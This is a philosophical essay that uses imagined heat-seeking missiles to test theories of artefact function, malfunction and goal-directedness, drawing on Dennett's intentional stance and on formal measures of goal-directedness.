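A nutcracker is for cracking nuts even if nobody ever cracks one with it. As Bigelow and Pargetter explained in *Functions* (1987), this is puzzling because people seem to be describing a present object by a future event that may never happen. A plan removes the puzzle, because somebody thought of cracking nuts before the nutcracker existed, and that thought helped to bring it about. The thought was about cracking nuts even if the nutcracker is never used. *Functions From Regulation* sets out the same view using a stapler, which gets its function from the content of the intentions that led to its production.

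Intentions also explain how new devices get their functions. The first missile of a new model plainly has a function, which is a problem for a rival theory that traces functions to a history of selection. On that theory, manufacturers go on making nutcrackers because earlier ones cracked nuts, but the first missile has no such history. According to *Function and Probability*, supporters of the rival theory who addressed this problem appealed to intentions, holding that a new device's function is whatever the people responsible for making it thought it was for.

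Designers' intentions also help explain how a device can malfunction. A stopped clock and a stone both fail to tell the time, but only the clock is broken, because somebody meant it to tell the time. Tugby requires every theory of function to distinguish malfunctioning from having no function, and a theory based on intentions does this easily. Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, report the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker's argument that malfunction in an artefact refers to what its designers or users intend. They also quote Fodor's remark that "[d]esign (as opposed to mere order) requires a designer".

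From here it seems a short step to goals:

1. An artefact has the function that people intend it to have.
2. It malfunctions when it fails to do what they intended.
3. Hitting aircraft is one more thing that people intend a missile to do, so it is the missile's goal for the same reason that stapling is the stapler's function.

If this argument works, the missile that followed a flare was still pursuing an enemy aircraft. But the third step treats a goal as a kind of function, and a stapler has a function without pursuing anything. We can test this step by imagining missiles whose mechanisms do something other than what their makers intended.

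### Four missiles

A firm sets out to build a heat-seeking missile, but its engineers have misunderstood their sensor, which sends the fins the same signal wherever the heat is. Every missile of this model, the "dud," flies straight like a bullet.

In one thought experiment, a lorry carrying parts crashes, and by coincidence the parts jolt together into a working heat-seeking missile that nobody made.

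The chimney-seeker does something its makers never intended. Rosenblueth and Wiener accepted in 1950 that a weapon could do this. Its engineers chose a sensor that responds strongly to factory chimneys and hardly at all to aircraft engines. Wherever a pilot aims it, the missile turns towards the nearest chimney, and it corrects its course if the wind blows it aside.

In a final case, two firms build physically identical rockets that steer towards heat. One firm wants its rockets to ram drones, and the other wants them to mark the hottest part of forest fires.

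We can naturally say that the dud is *for* hitting aircraft, but it is much less natural to say that it is after them, since it does nothing that a bullet doesn't do. The reverse is true of the accidental missile, which follows an aircraft through every turn even though nobody meant it for anything.

Bigelow and Pargetter imagined a world that, like the accidental missile, came about by chance. It is exactly like the real one, except that it began five minutes ago. If functions need earlier plans, no nutcracker in that world has a function, which they found hard to believe. Someone who favours intentions could answer that people in that world mean their nutcrackers to crack nuts, even if they have meant this for no more than five minutes, but this answer relies on the intentions of users rather than designers.

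Bigelow and Pargetter's own theory comes close to that answer. They treated a function as a disposition. A part of an organism has a function if it makes the organism more likely to survive in its natural habitat, even if it is the first part of its kind. An artefact has a function if its effects make people inclined to select it. People's ideas still matter, but these are the ideas they have when they select the artefact, not the plans made before the first prototype. Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, gave such plans even less weight and judged what an artefact is for mainly by what it would be good at.

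The table applies these views to the four cases. The column on steering gives the goal according to the feedback account. The last two columns take what Bigelow and Pargetter, and then Dennett, wrote about other artefacts and extend it to missiles.

| | What designers intended | How it steers | What people would now choose it for | What it would be good at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dud | to hit aircraft, though it always fails | no goal | not homing, since it has no such effect | not homing, perhaps serving as ballast |
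| Accidental missile | nothing | to reach heat | to hit aircraft, if anyone would choose it for that | to hit aircraft |
| Chimney-seeker | to hit aircraft, though it always fails | to reach chimneys | perhaps to hit chimneys | perhaps to hit chimneys |
| Twins | one to ram drones, the other to mark fires | both to reach heat | depends on who is choosing | the same for both |

*Function and Probability* counts it as a severe drawback of intention-based functions that they vary with the intentions people attribute to designers, even when everything else stays the same. The twins are an example. This variation seems acceptable for functions, since two people can tie identical knots in identical handkerchiefs, one as a reminder of a birthday and the other of a dentist's appointment. It is harder to accept for goals. If somebody swapped the rockets in a warehouse one night, each firm would fire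 the other's rocket and never notice, because the parts alone determine how each rocket turns.

A defender of intentions can retreat to the view that a goal requires both a suitable mechanism and a suitable intention. On this view, the dud has no goal because it lacks the mechanism, and the chimney-seeker has none because nobody meant it to reach chimneys. The second conclusion is odd, because predicting where the missile will go requires treating chimneys as what it steers for, whatever its designers wanted.

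The accidental missile is an even harder case for this compromise, which implies that the missile pursues nothing even as it closes on an aircraft. Vermaas and colleagues report an argument by Ruth Millikan that offers some help. She discussed an organism that had acquired rational dispositions entirely by accident, and thought it would be foolish to expect it to keep appearing rational. A missile that came together in a road crash might likewise fall apart at the first turn. But a device's history, though good evidence about its mechanism, is not part of that mechanism. The crash gives us a reason to doubt that the missile will keep working, and an engineer who opened it and found every joint sound would no longer have that reason.

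### A function for the missile, a goal for its steering

A tidier response separates function from goal. The missile as a whole has a function, which depends on people, while its steering has a goal that doesn't depend on them. The dud then has only a function, like a coat peg, and the accidental missile has only a goal. The chimney-seeker's function is to hit aircraft, but its goal is to reach chimneys. The twins have the same goal but different functions.

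This fits all four cases, but the distinction is not really between the whole missile and its steering, because the steering has an intended function too. *Technical Functions as Dispositions* explains that engineers divide a device's overall function into sub-functions that together amount to it. To bring down an aircraft, a missile has to detect heat, turn towards it and explode nearby, and designers give each of these jobs to some part. The steering unit's intended function is to turn the missile towards aircraft. It has this function because of what the designers wanted from it, and it has a goal because of what it does. In a good missile the function and the goal match, because the designers chose a mechanism that would make them match.

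The goal cannot provide a standard for judging the mechanism itself. Suppose a worker connects two wires the wrong way round, so that the fins turn the missile away from heat. In the earlier formula for a torpedo's corrections, where k is the fraction of the error that each correction removes, this makes k negative. If k = −0.5, an error of 100 metres grows to 150 and then to 225. The buyer would call the missile faulty, but nothing in the circuit makes the reversed wiring a mistake. Another firm might connect the same sensor and fins in the same way on purpose, to build a drone that avoids fires, and that drone would be working correctly.

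Malfunctioning is therefore different from failing to reach a goal. If an aircraft outruns a working missile, the missile fails to reach its goal without malfunctioning. The miswired missile malfunctions, but it can't fail at the goal of reaching heat because it doesn't have that goal. A missile with a burnt-out sensor malfunctions in that it pursues nothing at all.

One could try to explain malfunction without intentions by comparing the missile with others of its model, but this would miss faults they all share. Bigelow and Pargetter mention theories by Christopher Boorse and William Wimsatt that tie functions to what is statistically normal in a class of organisms. By a similar standard, the miswired missile is faulty because most missiles of its model turn towards heat. But if the error was in the assembly instructions, every missile of the model would turn away from heat. They would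 all count as normal, and a customer would have no grounds for complaint.

Bigelow and Pargetter's theory can explain why a sound part keeps its function in a broken system. They say a healthy organ keeps its function when other organs fail because it would help the creature survive if the others were working. In the same way, a good sensor keeps its function in a missile with jammed fins. The jammed fins are harder to explain, because if a function is a disposition and the fins have lost that disposition, it is not clear why steering is still their function.

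Perhaps the missile does not need a standard of its own. Vaesen (2006), in *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, describes the standard view that norms apply only to human agents. On that view, "the fins ought to have turned the other way" is presumably a loose way of saying that somebody ought to have wired them properly. Vaesen disagrees and defends a second kind of norm, which applies to artefacts themselves. Even if the standard view is right, people's intentions determine less than the original argument claimed, because they determine whether a missile is in working order but not what a working missile steers toward.

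### Designers, makers and users

If intentions determine functions, it matters whose intentions they are. A ministry orders a missile, engineers design it, workers assemble it and pilots fire it, and these people may not all want the same thing. In her chapter in *Doing Things with Things*, Beth Preston separates the roles of designer, maker and user but notes that they mix in practice. Designers ask makers and users for advice, who sometimes also offer it unasked or insist on it. Anyone who bases functions on intentions therefore has to explain how a group can have an intention. Preston sets that problem aside and asks whether a designer's intention is enough to establish a function. She thinks the answer depends on how the intention relates to the artefact, not on how many people share it.

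Sometimes nobody has the relevant intention. Bigelow and Pargetter describe toolmakers who copy a tool as exactly as they can because it works well, without knowing why it does. Its shape may have the function of balancing the tool even though no one ever had balance in mind. They also worried, more generally, that the theory may be circular. It explains how a nutcracker can be directed at a future result, cracked nuts, by appealing to a plan, but a plan is also directed at a future result. Many philosophers expect to explain plans and other representations partly in terms of functions, and if they are right, the theory relies on functions to explain functions.

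Wybo Houkes and Vermaas give designers and users a share each. What matters on their account is a use plan, a series of actions with a goal, which designers pass on to users. Someone is justified in ascribing a function to an object if that person

- believes that the object has a certain capacity, and that carrying out the plan leads to its goal partly because of that capacity;
- can justify these beliefs; and
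- either communicated the plan and the beliefs to other people, or received the plan along with testimony that its designer has these beliefs.

For Houkes and Vermaas, designing is primarily making and communicating such a plan, whether or not the plan involves a new object. A farmer who finds the accidental missile, works out how to fire it and teaches the neighbours has designed something in this sense. One object can also have several functions. The same aspirin tablet can be a painkiller in one plan and a blood thinner in another, which calls for a lower daily dose.

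Some plans for using a device have social backing, typically because acknowledged designers made them, and following such a plan is proper use. Malfunction is possible because these designers make mistakes, so proper use does not always work. This fits the dud well, since pilots who followed the manual used it properly and it did not work.

But the theory also implies that if early tests had misleadingly suggested that the dud could home, its designers could have been justified in ascribing homing to it as a function, although it cannot home. Vaccari makes a related objection to the Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts programme, which this work is part of. He thinks the programme helps explain how people come to have justified beliefs about functions but doesn't give a persuasive account of what artefacts are. A pilot may be justified in believing that a missile is for hitting aircraft, but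 constitutive dependence concerns what makes that belief true.

### Judging a device by what it would be good at

Dennett argues in a 1990 paper that nobody's intentions decide conclusively what an artefact is for. He begins with literary critics who held that an author's opinion does not settle what a poem means, and extends the point to artefacts. Someone who sets out to invent a new kind of alarm clock may produce what is really only a paperweight. The inventor, Dennett writes, is "just another user", who generally knows more about the device than other people but can still be wrong about what it is for.

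Dennett finds support for his view in how historians work when they cannot ask a device's designers. The Antikythera mechanism is a set of ancient Greek bronze gears found in a shipwreck in 1900. Researchers calculated how its wheels would turn and interpreted it as an accurate representation of the planets' motions as people then understood them. Dennett takes the fact that it would have been a good planetarium as proof that it was one.

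The same reasoning can count against a suggestion about what a device was for. The architectural historian Viollet-le-Duc thought a device called a cerce was movable staging that builders used to make cathedral vaults. A later historian, John Fitchen, replied that it would have been too weak when extended and would have left irregularities that the vaults do not have. He concluded that it was only an adjustable template.

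An artefact can also lose its function when something better comes along. Dennett notes that, compared with the competition, old flat irons are now much better as bookends than as irons. He first writes that users decide what a device is for, but later gives them no more authority than authors, because users are not omniscient and what is useful can change quickly. He concludes that "What is it for?" need not have a single right answer.

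He applies this to robots that act on internal representations of their purposes. If a robot does something ambiguous, its users can ask what it would have made most sense for the robot to mean. If that doesn't settle it, they can ask the designers, but the designers may have lost the plans, or the robot may have changed in response to its surroundings in ways they can't decipher. What the designers say is valuable evidence, but it isn't decisive. A simple missile doesn't change in this way, so its designers are more reliable sources than a robot's, but they can still be wrong. If they said the chimney-seeker was really after aircraft, its next flight toward a chimney would be evidence against them.

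Malfunction is also a problem for Dennett. The miswired missile would be bad at hitting aircraft but would work well as ballast, so it is not obvious why he should call it a broken missile. Using the historians' method, an interpreter can look for a good design that the object almost fits and treat the mismatch as the fault. Nobody would put a heat sensor and movable fins in ballast, but they make sense in a homing missile with two wires crossed. However, a drone for avoiding fires also needs a heat sensor and movable fins, and the object fits that design without any mismatch. An explosive charge might show that the object is a missile, but an interpreter who had only the steering unit could not tell which design was intended.

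### Evidence from psychology and archaeology

Krist Vaesen and Melissa van Amerongen replied in 2008 that people do not, and should not, interpret artefacts by optimality alone. León and Lawler (2019), in *La hermenéutica artefactual de Daniel Dennett*, describe the experiments behind this reply. In one from 1999, the psychologist Deborah Kelemen told participants about someone who built a device to stretch clothes that had shrunk in the wash. The inventor later gave it to a friend, who used it to stretch their back, and this became its usual use. Most participants still said that the device was for stretching clothes.

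In other experiments, an object's physical features or current use mattered more than its designer's intention. Chaigneau described an inventor who wanted to make a mop and attached nylon strips to a long wooden pole. Nylon is no good for soaking up water, and participants were unwilling to call the result a mop. Siegel and Callanan used stories similar to Kelemen's, except that many people had taken up the new use. Their participants gave the widespread use more weight than the original intention.

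Vaesen and van Amerongen thought they could leave this disagreement open, because even the psychologists who stress physical features and use accept that designers' intentions matter to some degree. León and Lawler answer that Dennett wanted to pick out the part of people's practice that works well, not describe all of it, and that he could regard appeals to original intentions as a part worth dropping. They concede that his account would face a problem if such appeals turned out to be central and irreplaceable.

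Chaigneau's experiment is the closest of these to the missile cases. Like the dud, the nylon mop was made for a job it was poorly suited to do, and participants did not think its inventor's intention made up for the material. But they were judging what an object is, or what it is for, and a mop does not correct its own movements. Their answers are therefore weak evidence about whether a maker's intention could give a device a goal.

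Vaesen and van Amerongen give the archaeological example of ancient jars known as the Babylonian or Baghdad batteries. The jars contain iron and copper and have everything they need to work as electric cells, so they would count as batteries if judged by what they would be good at. León and Lawler report that researchers generally reject this idea, in one case because chemical analysis showed that the expected reaction had not taken place. The alternative is that the jars held sacred scrolls. Vermaas and colleagues explain that, in that case, the makers used iron and copper because they believed these metals protected the scrolls against divine terror.

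León and Lawler think this example fails as an objection to Dennett, because archaeologists want to know what people actually did with the jars, and Dennett was not offering a method for finding that out. He could say that the jars were in some sense batteries, although their owners did not know it. They admit that critics might fairly attack him on this point. They also suggest that when Dennett mentions a designer's reasons, he means those of a hypothetical designer, whom the interpreter imagines to work out what the thing does well. It would not matter whether the real designer ever had those reasons.

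A future archaeologist who dug up one of the twin rockets could learn from tests that it steers towards heat, but not whether it came from the firm that rammed drones or the firm that marked fires. That would require the firms' records, or at least the remains of a drone nearby.

### Two design stances

Dennett calls this general way of interpreting things the design stance. Someone who adopts it predicts what a thing will do by assuming that its parts have functions and perform them properly. For example, people who know what each part of a radio is for can predict how it will behave without working through the physics. The design stance differs from the physical stance, which relies on a thing's physical state and the laws of nature, and from the intentional stance, which treats the thing as a rational agent.

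Vermaas and colleagues argue that Dennett describes the design stance in two incompatible ways. In 1990 he treats designers' intentions as irrelevant. Elsewhere he explains the stance by reverse engineering, which he describes as reconstructing the reasons that the original engineers had. León and Lawler see no inconsistency, since assuming a designer can be a useful way to make predictions even when the assumption is false. Vermaas and colleagues propose replacing the design stance with two:

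- In the *teleological design stance*, the person making the prediction assigns the functions and assumes nothing about a designer.
- In the *intentional designer stance*, that person assumes that a rational designer assigned the functions, and works out what the designer wanted and believed.

They argue that engineers use both notions of function. After a gas explosion, investigators may find that a spark from an electrical switch made it function as a detonator, without supposing that anyone designed it to. But when engineers say that a buzzer's function is to make a sound, they mean the function its designer gave it. A designer's beliefs can also explain behaviour that otherwise looks irrational. European customers may wonder why a website asks separately for their country and their state, until they realise that its designer was probably American.

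Both stances are useful with a missile. An engineer investigating why one followed a flare can describe its sensor as a flare detector, because it worked as one that day. An engineer asking why the missile had no means of telling flares from engines has to consider what its designers believed about the enemy. But neither stance makes the function independent of people. Vermaas and colleagues adopt Searle's idea that a function is a capacity somebody assigns to a thing in light of some value or purpose. In the teleological design stance, the investigator assigns it.

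Vermaas and colleagues concede that having two stances does not seem to solve Baker's problem about malfunction. Dennett wants to interpret artefacts and organisms in the same way. If crossed wires are a fault in a missile only because of what people intend, then either a broken wing is a fault in a falcon only because of somebody's intentions, or missiles and falcons malfunction in different senses. The first option is hard to reconcile with explaining wings by natural selection, and the second conflicts with Dennett's aim. He could avoid both by making the faults independent of intentions. But Baker thought that the design stance would then collapse into the physical one, and it is hard to find a purely physical fact that makes crossed wires a fault and not just another way of connecting them.

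## Is the missile's goal a fact about it or a way of predicting it?

Dennett's account of goals starts with someone who has to predict what a thing will do. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he used the example of a chess-playing computer to describe three strategies for making such predictions, one of which is the design stance.

Someone taking the physical stance could in principle use the laws of nature to predict every move, but the labour would be enormous. People mostly use this stance for breakdowns, such as predicting that an unplugged computer won't reply, which takes no knowledge of chess programs. The design stance requires knowledge of the program, and Dennett thought the best chess computers of the time had become too complex for even their designers to predict this way. An opponent's best hope was the intentional stance, which meant working out the most rational move, given the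 aim of checkmate, the rules and the computer's information about the board, and expecting the computer to play it.

One person can use all three ways of predicting a computer, as its opponent, redesigner and repairer. Dennett called something an intentional system if people can at least sometimes predict it in the third way, by attributing beliefs and desires to it. The definition doesn't require the system really to have them. An opponent who speaks instead of the computer's "information" and "goal-specifications" will make the same predictions.

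### One missile, three predictions

Suppose a heat-seeking missile is chasing an aircraft that starts to turn left. To predict the missile's path from the physical stance, one would need to know the radiation falling on its sensor, the voltages in its circuits, the angle of its fins and the density of the air. The calculation would be long, but it would still work if a fin had cracked.

From the design stance, the steering law is enough. It gives the missile's exact rate of turn, as long as nothing is broken.

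The pilot may know none of this. But if the pilot treats the missile as an agent that wants to hit the aircraft and can see where it is, the pilot can immediately predict that it will cut the corner. This prediction doesn't specify the rate of turn, but it would hold equally well for a missile with a different gain or kind of sensor.

With a simple missile, though, the pilot's method soon goes wrong. If the aircraft flies behind a hill, a rational pursuer would head for the far side and wait for it to come out. A simple missile loses the signal. The pilot can explain its pursuit of a flare by supposing that it mistakes the flare for an aircraft, but a rational agent would learn from repeated mistakes. Dennett noted that as such imperfections come to light, intentional predictions become more and more cumbersome, until one drops the assumption of rationality and falls back on the design stance.

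So the intentional stance doesn't help someone who already knows the steering law predict any single turn. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, imagined an even worse case for the stance, where someone treats a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The lectern does stay put, but everybody already knew it would, and the person chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

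The intentional stance is more useful for the missile than for the lectern. The steering law gives the rate of turn at each moment, so predicting where the flight ends means adding up all the turns, while the intentional stance gives the likely ending at once. It also shows what different devices have in common. A torpedo that follows sound, a missile that points straight at heat and a missile that uses the line-of-sight law may share no parts or steering rule, yet they all tend to close on their targets.

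The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), wanted to make this sort of unification a requirement. Under his "unity condition", we may explain an animal's behavior by its wants and thoughts only if doing so groups together episodes that no single mechanism covers. An animal may run after one meal, climb to another and dig for a third, prompted by a smell one day and a sound the next. These episodes are united only by being ways of getting food. But if a creature waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, the chemical trigger fully explains the waving, so saying that the creature wants food adds nothing to the explanation.

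Bennett thought thermostats fail this test, and a missile with one sensor and one steering law seems to fail it too. A missile that could find aircraft by heat, radar or engine noise, and switch when one method stopped working, would do better. Bennett stressed that the test concerns how complex a thing's behaviour is, not whether it is an animal or an artefact.

### Are goals a matter of convenience?

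If having a goal only means being easier to predict in a certain way, the missile seems to have a goal for the pilot but not for the engineer. The phrase "may be interpreted" in the 1943 paper raised a similar worry. Dennett admitted that he had sometimes invited this reading of his view, and he set out to discourage it. He argued that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work if they did is "perfectly objective".

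Dennett developed the point with an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. To Martians clever enough to predict everything people do from the motions of particles, human beings would be like thermostats, so it may seem that human beings have beliefs and desires only for less clever observers. Dennett answered that the Martians could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers would move in dialling a number to order 500 shares in General Motors. But they would miss a real pattern if they didn't realise that countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market.

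In the same way, Martians could predict each turn of a missile without noticing that it would also have reached the aircraft after a gust of wind, or if the aircraft had turned right. They could work out those cases one at a time, but they would lack a statement that covers them all. It isn't obvious that someone who lacks such a summary has missed a fact.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposed that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every data point, whether or not anyone has ever thought of that description. He illustrated this with several pictures made of 900 dots. Each had ten rows of alternating blocks, ten black dots and then ten white, with a different proportion of random errors. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, a bit being one yes-or-no answer. Sending the rule for the blocks and a list of exceptions usually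 takes fewer bits, but it saved none for the picture with the most errors.

To apply this test to a missile, suppose that at each of 900 moments a heat source is to the missile's left or right, and the missile turns one way or the other. Listing the turns takes 900 bits. Someone who already knows where the source was at each moment can replace the list with "towards the source, except at moments 57, 212 and so on". Identifying one of the 900 moments takes 10 bits, so 20 exceptions take 200 bits, plus a few for the rule. This simple method saves nothing once there are 90 exceptions, and a missile that turned at random would have about 450 exceptions.

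Dennett's other example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell is off. These rules fix the whole future of the grid. Yet some groups of cells keep their form as they move across it, and in principle someone could build a working computer out of such groups and have it play chess. An observer who realised this could predict what the grid would do by looking for a good chess move, instead of updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. The chess player is real, even though it is nothing over and above the cells and their rules. Dennett would presumably say that the missile's goal is likewise real without being another part alongside the sensor and fins.

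Dennett called this position mild realism. It lies between Fodor's view, on which the pattern we see in people's behaviour must come from structures in the brain, and the view he ascribed to Richard Rorty, on which the pattern exists only in the minds of observers. Against Rorty, Dennett pointed out that astrologers also find elaborate patterns in human affairs, but nobody has got rich by betting on them. By contrast, anyone who bet that heat-seeking missiles would turn towards heat would do well.

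### Two patterns in the same flights

More than one pattern can be real in this sense. Dennett described two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the same series of events. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and expects few. Both can make money, and Dennett thought there need be no further fact about whose pattern is right. He thought the same could be true of two interpretations of a person's mind, even if they sometimes led to very different predictions.

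Suppose Jones bets that a missile will reach the aircraft and Brown bets that it will reach the hottest thing in view. In 100 firings, the aircraft releases a flare 10 times, the missile follows the flare each time, and nothing else goes wrong. Jones wins 90 bets and Brown wins 100. Brown's rule is better because it is more accurate and no more complicated. Jones's pattern is still real, and it may suit someone who can see aircraft but not temperatures. The missile's behaviour objectively fits "after heat" very closely and "after aircraft" fairly closely. On Dennett's view, there may be no deeper fact that makes one of them *the* goal.

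Bennett thought that behaviour often provides more evidence than this. He imagined an animal that snaps at flies and sometimes at bits of bark that blow past. It may be mistaking the bark for a fly, or it may only want something small and dark. If it also catches flies in other ways, but passes up every other chance to eat bark, flies are its goal and snapping at bark is an error. A simple missile has no other way of dealing with aircraft, so this method gives no reason to call chasing a flare a mistake.

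In *True Believers*, Dennett pointed out that a thermostat's control unit could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its "belief" that the room is cold is hardly about rooms. As engineers added an eye that could recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel, the device would be suited to fewer other jobs, and its beliefs and desires would become more definite. By the same reasoning, a more elaborate missile that compared a heat source's shape and speed with those of aircraft, and ignored anything that fell like a flare, might have a better claim to be pursuing aircraft.

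This makes the goal objective and, to a considerable extent, intrinsic in the structural sense, because the pattern depends on how the missile would respond to its surroundings and not on whether anyone is watching. The pattern also doesn't depend on whether the missile benefits. It doesn't seem to require designers either, because a missile assembled by chance in a lorry crash would show the same pattern as one built in a factory. But Dennett doesn't conclude that machines have goals independently of people, because he also thinks that what a machine's states are about depends partly on what its owners want it for.

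### Fact, bias or useful shortcut?

Biologists face a version of the same question when they say that an organism or a process has a goal. In *Goal attributions in biology*, the philosopher Samir Okasha considers whether such statements describe an objective fact, reflect an anthropomorphic bias, or serve as a heuristic that is useful even if it isn't literally true.

Okasha gives three reasons to doubt that goal-directedness is an objective property shared by everything people call goal-directed. First, biologists in general seldom use the term, although they use "function" all the time. Second, the standard examples vary widely. Understanding how a tadpole turns into a frog does not help explain how a salamander regrows a leg or how a salmon finds the stream where it hatched. Third, psychologists have found that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none, so perhaps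 the examples share only our tendency to see purpose in them.

He thinks the most promising candidate for an objective property is a common mechanism, in which an inner state represents the goal and helps to bring it about. The representation needn't be conscious. A missile that steers to keep its line of sight from rotating might barely qualify, since it compares the rotation it senses with a fixed value of zero. But if that value represents anything, it represents "no rotation" rather than "aircraft".

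The charge of bias is sometimes fair. Portia spiders make long detours around obstacles to reach prey they lose sight of on the way, and they seem to survey the route before they set off. Experiments showed that they choose each direction by a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of vision, without planning at all. Describing them as planning would have made this harder to discover. It would be a similar mistake to infer from a missile's path that it must work out where the aircraft will be. However, bias can explain at most why a pilot says that the missile is after the plane, not why the missile turns whenever the plane does.

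Okasha defends the heuristic view for the way evolutionary biologists talk about what organisms want. They say, for example, that worker honeybees eat other workers' eggs because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. A bee's nervous system is too simple for it to want that. But talking this way treats the whole bee as having one overall aim, to which its traits contribute, and most of the time organisms do have this "unity of purpose". Parasites can disrupt it. The lancet liver fluke, which needs to get into a sheep, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening, where a sheep may eat it. Biologists who treated the ant as a unified agent would not understand its behaviour. Where the unity holds, though, Okasha thinks that talk of goals captures "a real pattern in nature", which brings his heuristic view close to Dennett's mild realism.

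A missile has a similar unity, because its sensor, fins and fuse all contribute to a hit, so it helps to think of it as one pursuer rather than a collection of parts. If it also had a timer that blew it up after a minute, to protect people on the ground, the timer would be like the fluke, since nobody could predict the explosion from the missile's "wanting" to reach the aircraft. Engineers gave the missile its unity, as natural selection gave the bee most of its own, but this shows only that the missile's unity depends causally on the engineers.

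The heuristic view fits the simple missile best of the three, provided we add, as Okasha does for organisms, that the heuristic works because of something real. The goal would be an objective fact in his stronger sense only if the missile had an inner representation of the aircraft, which the simple missile lacks.

### Putting a number on it

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a formula. They were mainly interested in how strongly AI systems pursue goals, but their illustration is a mouse. The cheese is to its left or right with equal probability, and the mouse goes one way or the other. The calculation has three steps:

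1. Choose what counts as the system's decision (here, which way to go) and what it might be aiming at (the cheese). A utility function expresses the aim by giving each outcome a value.
2. For every level of success that the system could have, from always failing to always succeeding, find the prediction that fits that level and otherwise assumes as little as possible. This allows for agents that pursue a goal badly.
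3. Take whichever of these predictions fits the actual behaviour best, and work out how much better it does than guessing at random.

In symbols, for a single decision,

score = highest average of [ln *m*(action) − ln(1/*n*)]

Here *m*(action) is the probability, under a prediction *m* from step 2, of the action the system then took in that situation, *n* is the number of available actions, and ln is the natural logarithm. "Highest" means using the *m* with the best average. For a series of decisions, one adds up the terms.

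Suppose that the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives a probability of 0.8 to going towards it and 0.2 to going away:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two actions.

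The flare is a good test of the measure. Suppose a missile can only turn left or right and always turns towards the hottest thing in view. In some encounters the aircraft releases a flare, which always burns on the opposite side from the aircraft.

| Encounters with a flare | Turns towards the aircraft | Score for "reach the hottest thing" | Score for "reach the aircraft" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
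| 1 in 5 | 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 0.69 | 0 |

If there are never any flares, the measure can't separate the two goals. Once there are some, the hot source scores higher, in line with Brown's bets. If flares became more common still, the aircraft's score would rise again, because the formula scores reliably avoiding something as highly as reliably reaching it. A miswired missile that always turned away from heat would score the full 0.69 for heat. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative in such cases.

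The measure always gives a system a score of zero for an outcome it cannot affect. This handles the case of the missile that runs out of speed and ends up on the seabed. If it would have ended up there whichever way it turned, its turns are no evidence that the seabed was its goal.

Easy goals also score lower than hard ones. MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent that had to reach a goal on a small grid without going over a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the agent's score for reaching it fell, even though it still behaved perfectly. They explain that more ways of behaving do well when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying.

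### What the score depends on

Someone has to choose which actions and outcomes to examine, and a bad choice can make almost anything look goal-directed. Any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. If flying straight counts as a bullet's "decision", the bullet is perfectly goal-directed towards flying straight, which is the same problem as with the lectern. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by looking at outcomes beyond the system's own actions. That excludes the bullet, but a ball in a bowl would still get the maximum score for reaching the bottom if someone treated the direction of its roll as a choice.

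The measure also compares the goal hypothesis only with random guessing. A high score for heat shows that "it is after heat" predicts the missile's turns better than chance. It doesn't show whether the hypothesis adds anything to the steering law, which was the engineer's question about the intentional stance.

Other mathematical work confirms how easily goals can be attributed to a system. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) imagine a theorist who studies a robot without knowing what its designer built it for. The theorist looks for any combination of goal and beliefs that would make the robot's behaviour the best possible. McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one such combination, and usually many. If a system's behaviour involves no chance, one combination always includes the belief that doing anything else would make success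 impossible. They doubt that this would often be a useful explanation, but their theory does not yet provide a way to rank it below better ones.

One response, proposed in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), is to check whether a system's physical workings are consistent with its having beliefs and acting on them to reach a goal, instead of comparing how well different stances predict its behavior. Another, used in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), is to compare an AI system's performance with the best it could achieve if it made full use of its capabilities. By that standard, a missile with a blurred sensor could be fully goal-directed even if it often missed, as long as it did as well as the sensor allowed.

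Two further papers are more sceptical. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out that if every outcome is worth nothing, all behaviour is equally good, so any system can be described as successfully pursuing that empty goal. Ruling out such cases requires a further principle, such as Dennett's appeal to usefulness, and the paper argues that the choice of principle is arbitrary. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) holds that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because each only shows how well a model fits a system.

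People choose whether to score a missile against the goal of reaching heat sources or the goal of reaching aircraft, but the missile's behaviour then determines the score. The sceptics therefore go too far if they mean that the answer is up to the observer. They are right only that the mathematics doesn't pick out one of these scores as measuring the missile's real goal.

MacDermott and colleagues' formula uses only how a system behaves, how its surroundings work, and which actions and outcomes someone has chosen to examine. The designers' intentions are not an input. Someone might use an engineer's plans to choose the outcomes, but the plans can't change the score for those outcomes. The two identical rockets, one built to ram drones and the other to mark forest fires, would therefore get the same score for any given goal in the same surroundings.

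## Is a purpose merely borrowed if someone built the thing that has it?

We can't tell from the two rockets' identical scores where their directedness comes from. A road sign that points to Oxford is about Oxford only because people put it up to guide drivers, and elsewhere the same marks might mean something different or nothing. Philosophers say the sign has derived intentionality, because its directedness comes from someone else. A driver's wish to reach Oxford doesn't seem to get its direction from anyone else. If that's right, the driver has original intentionality, which means being directed at something in one's own right.

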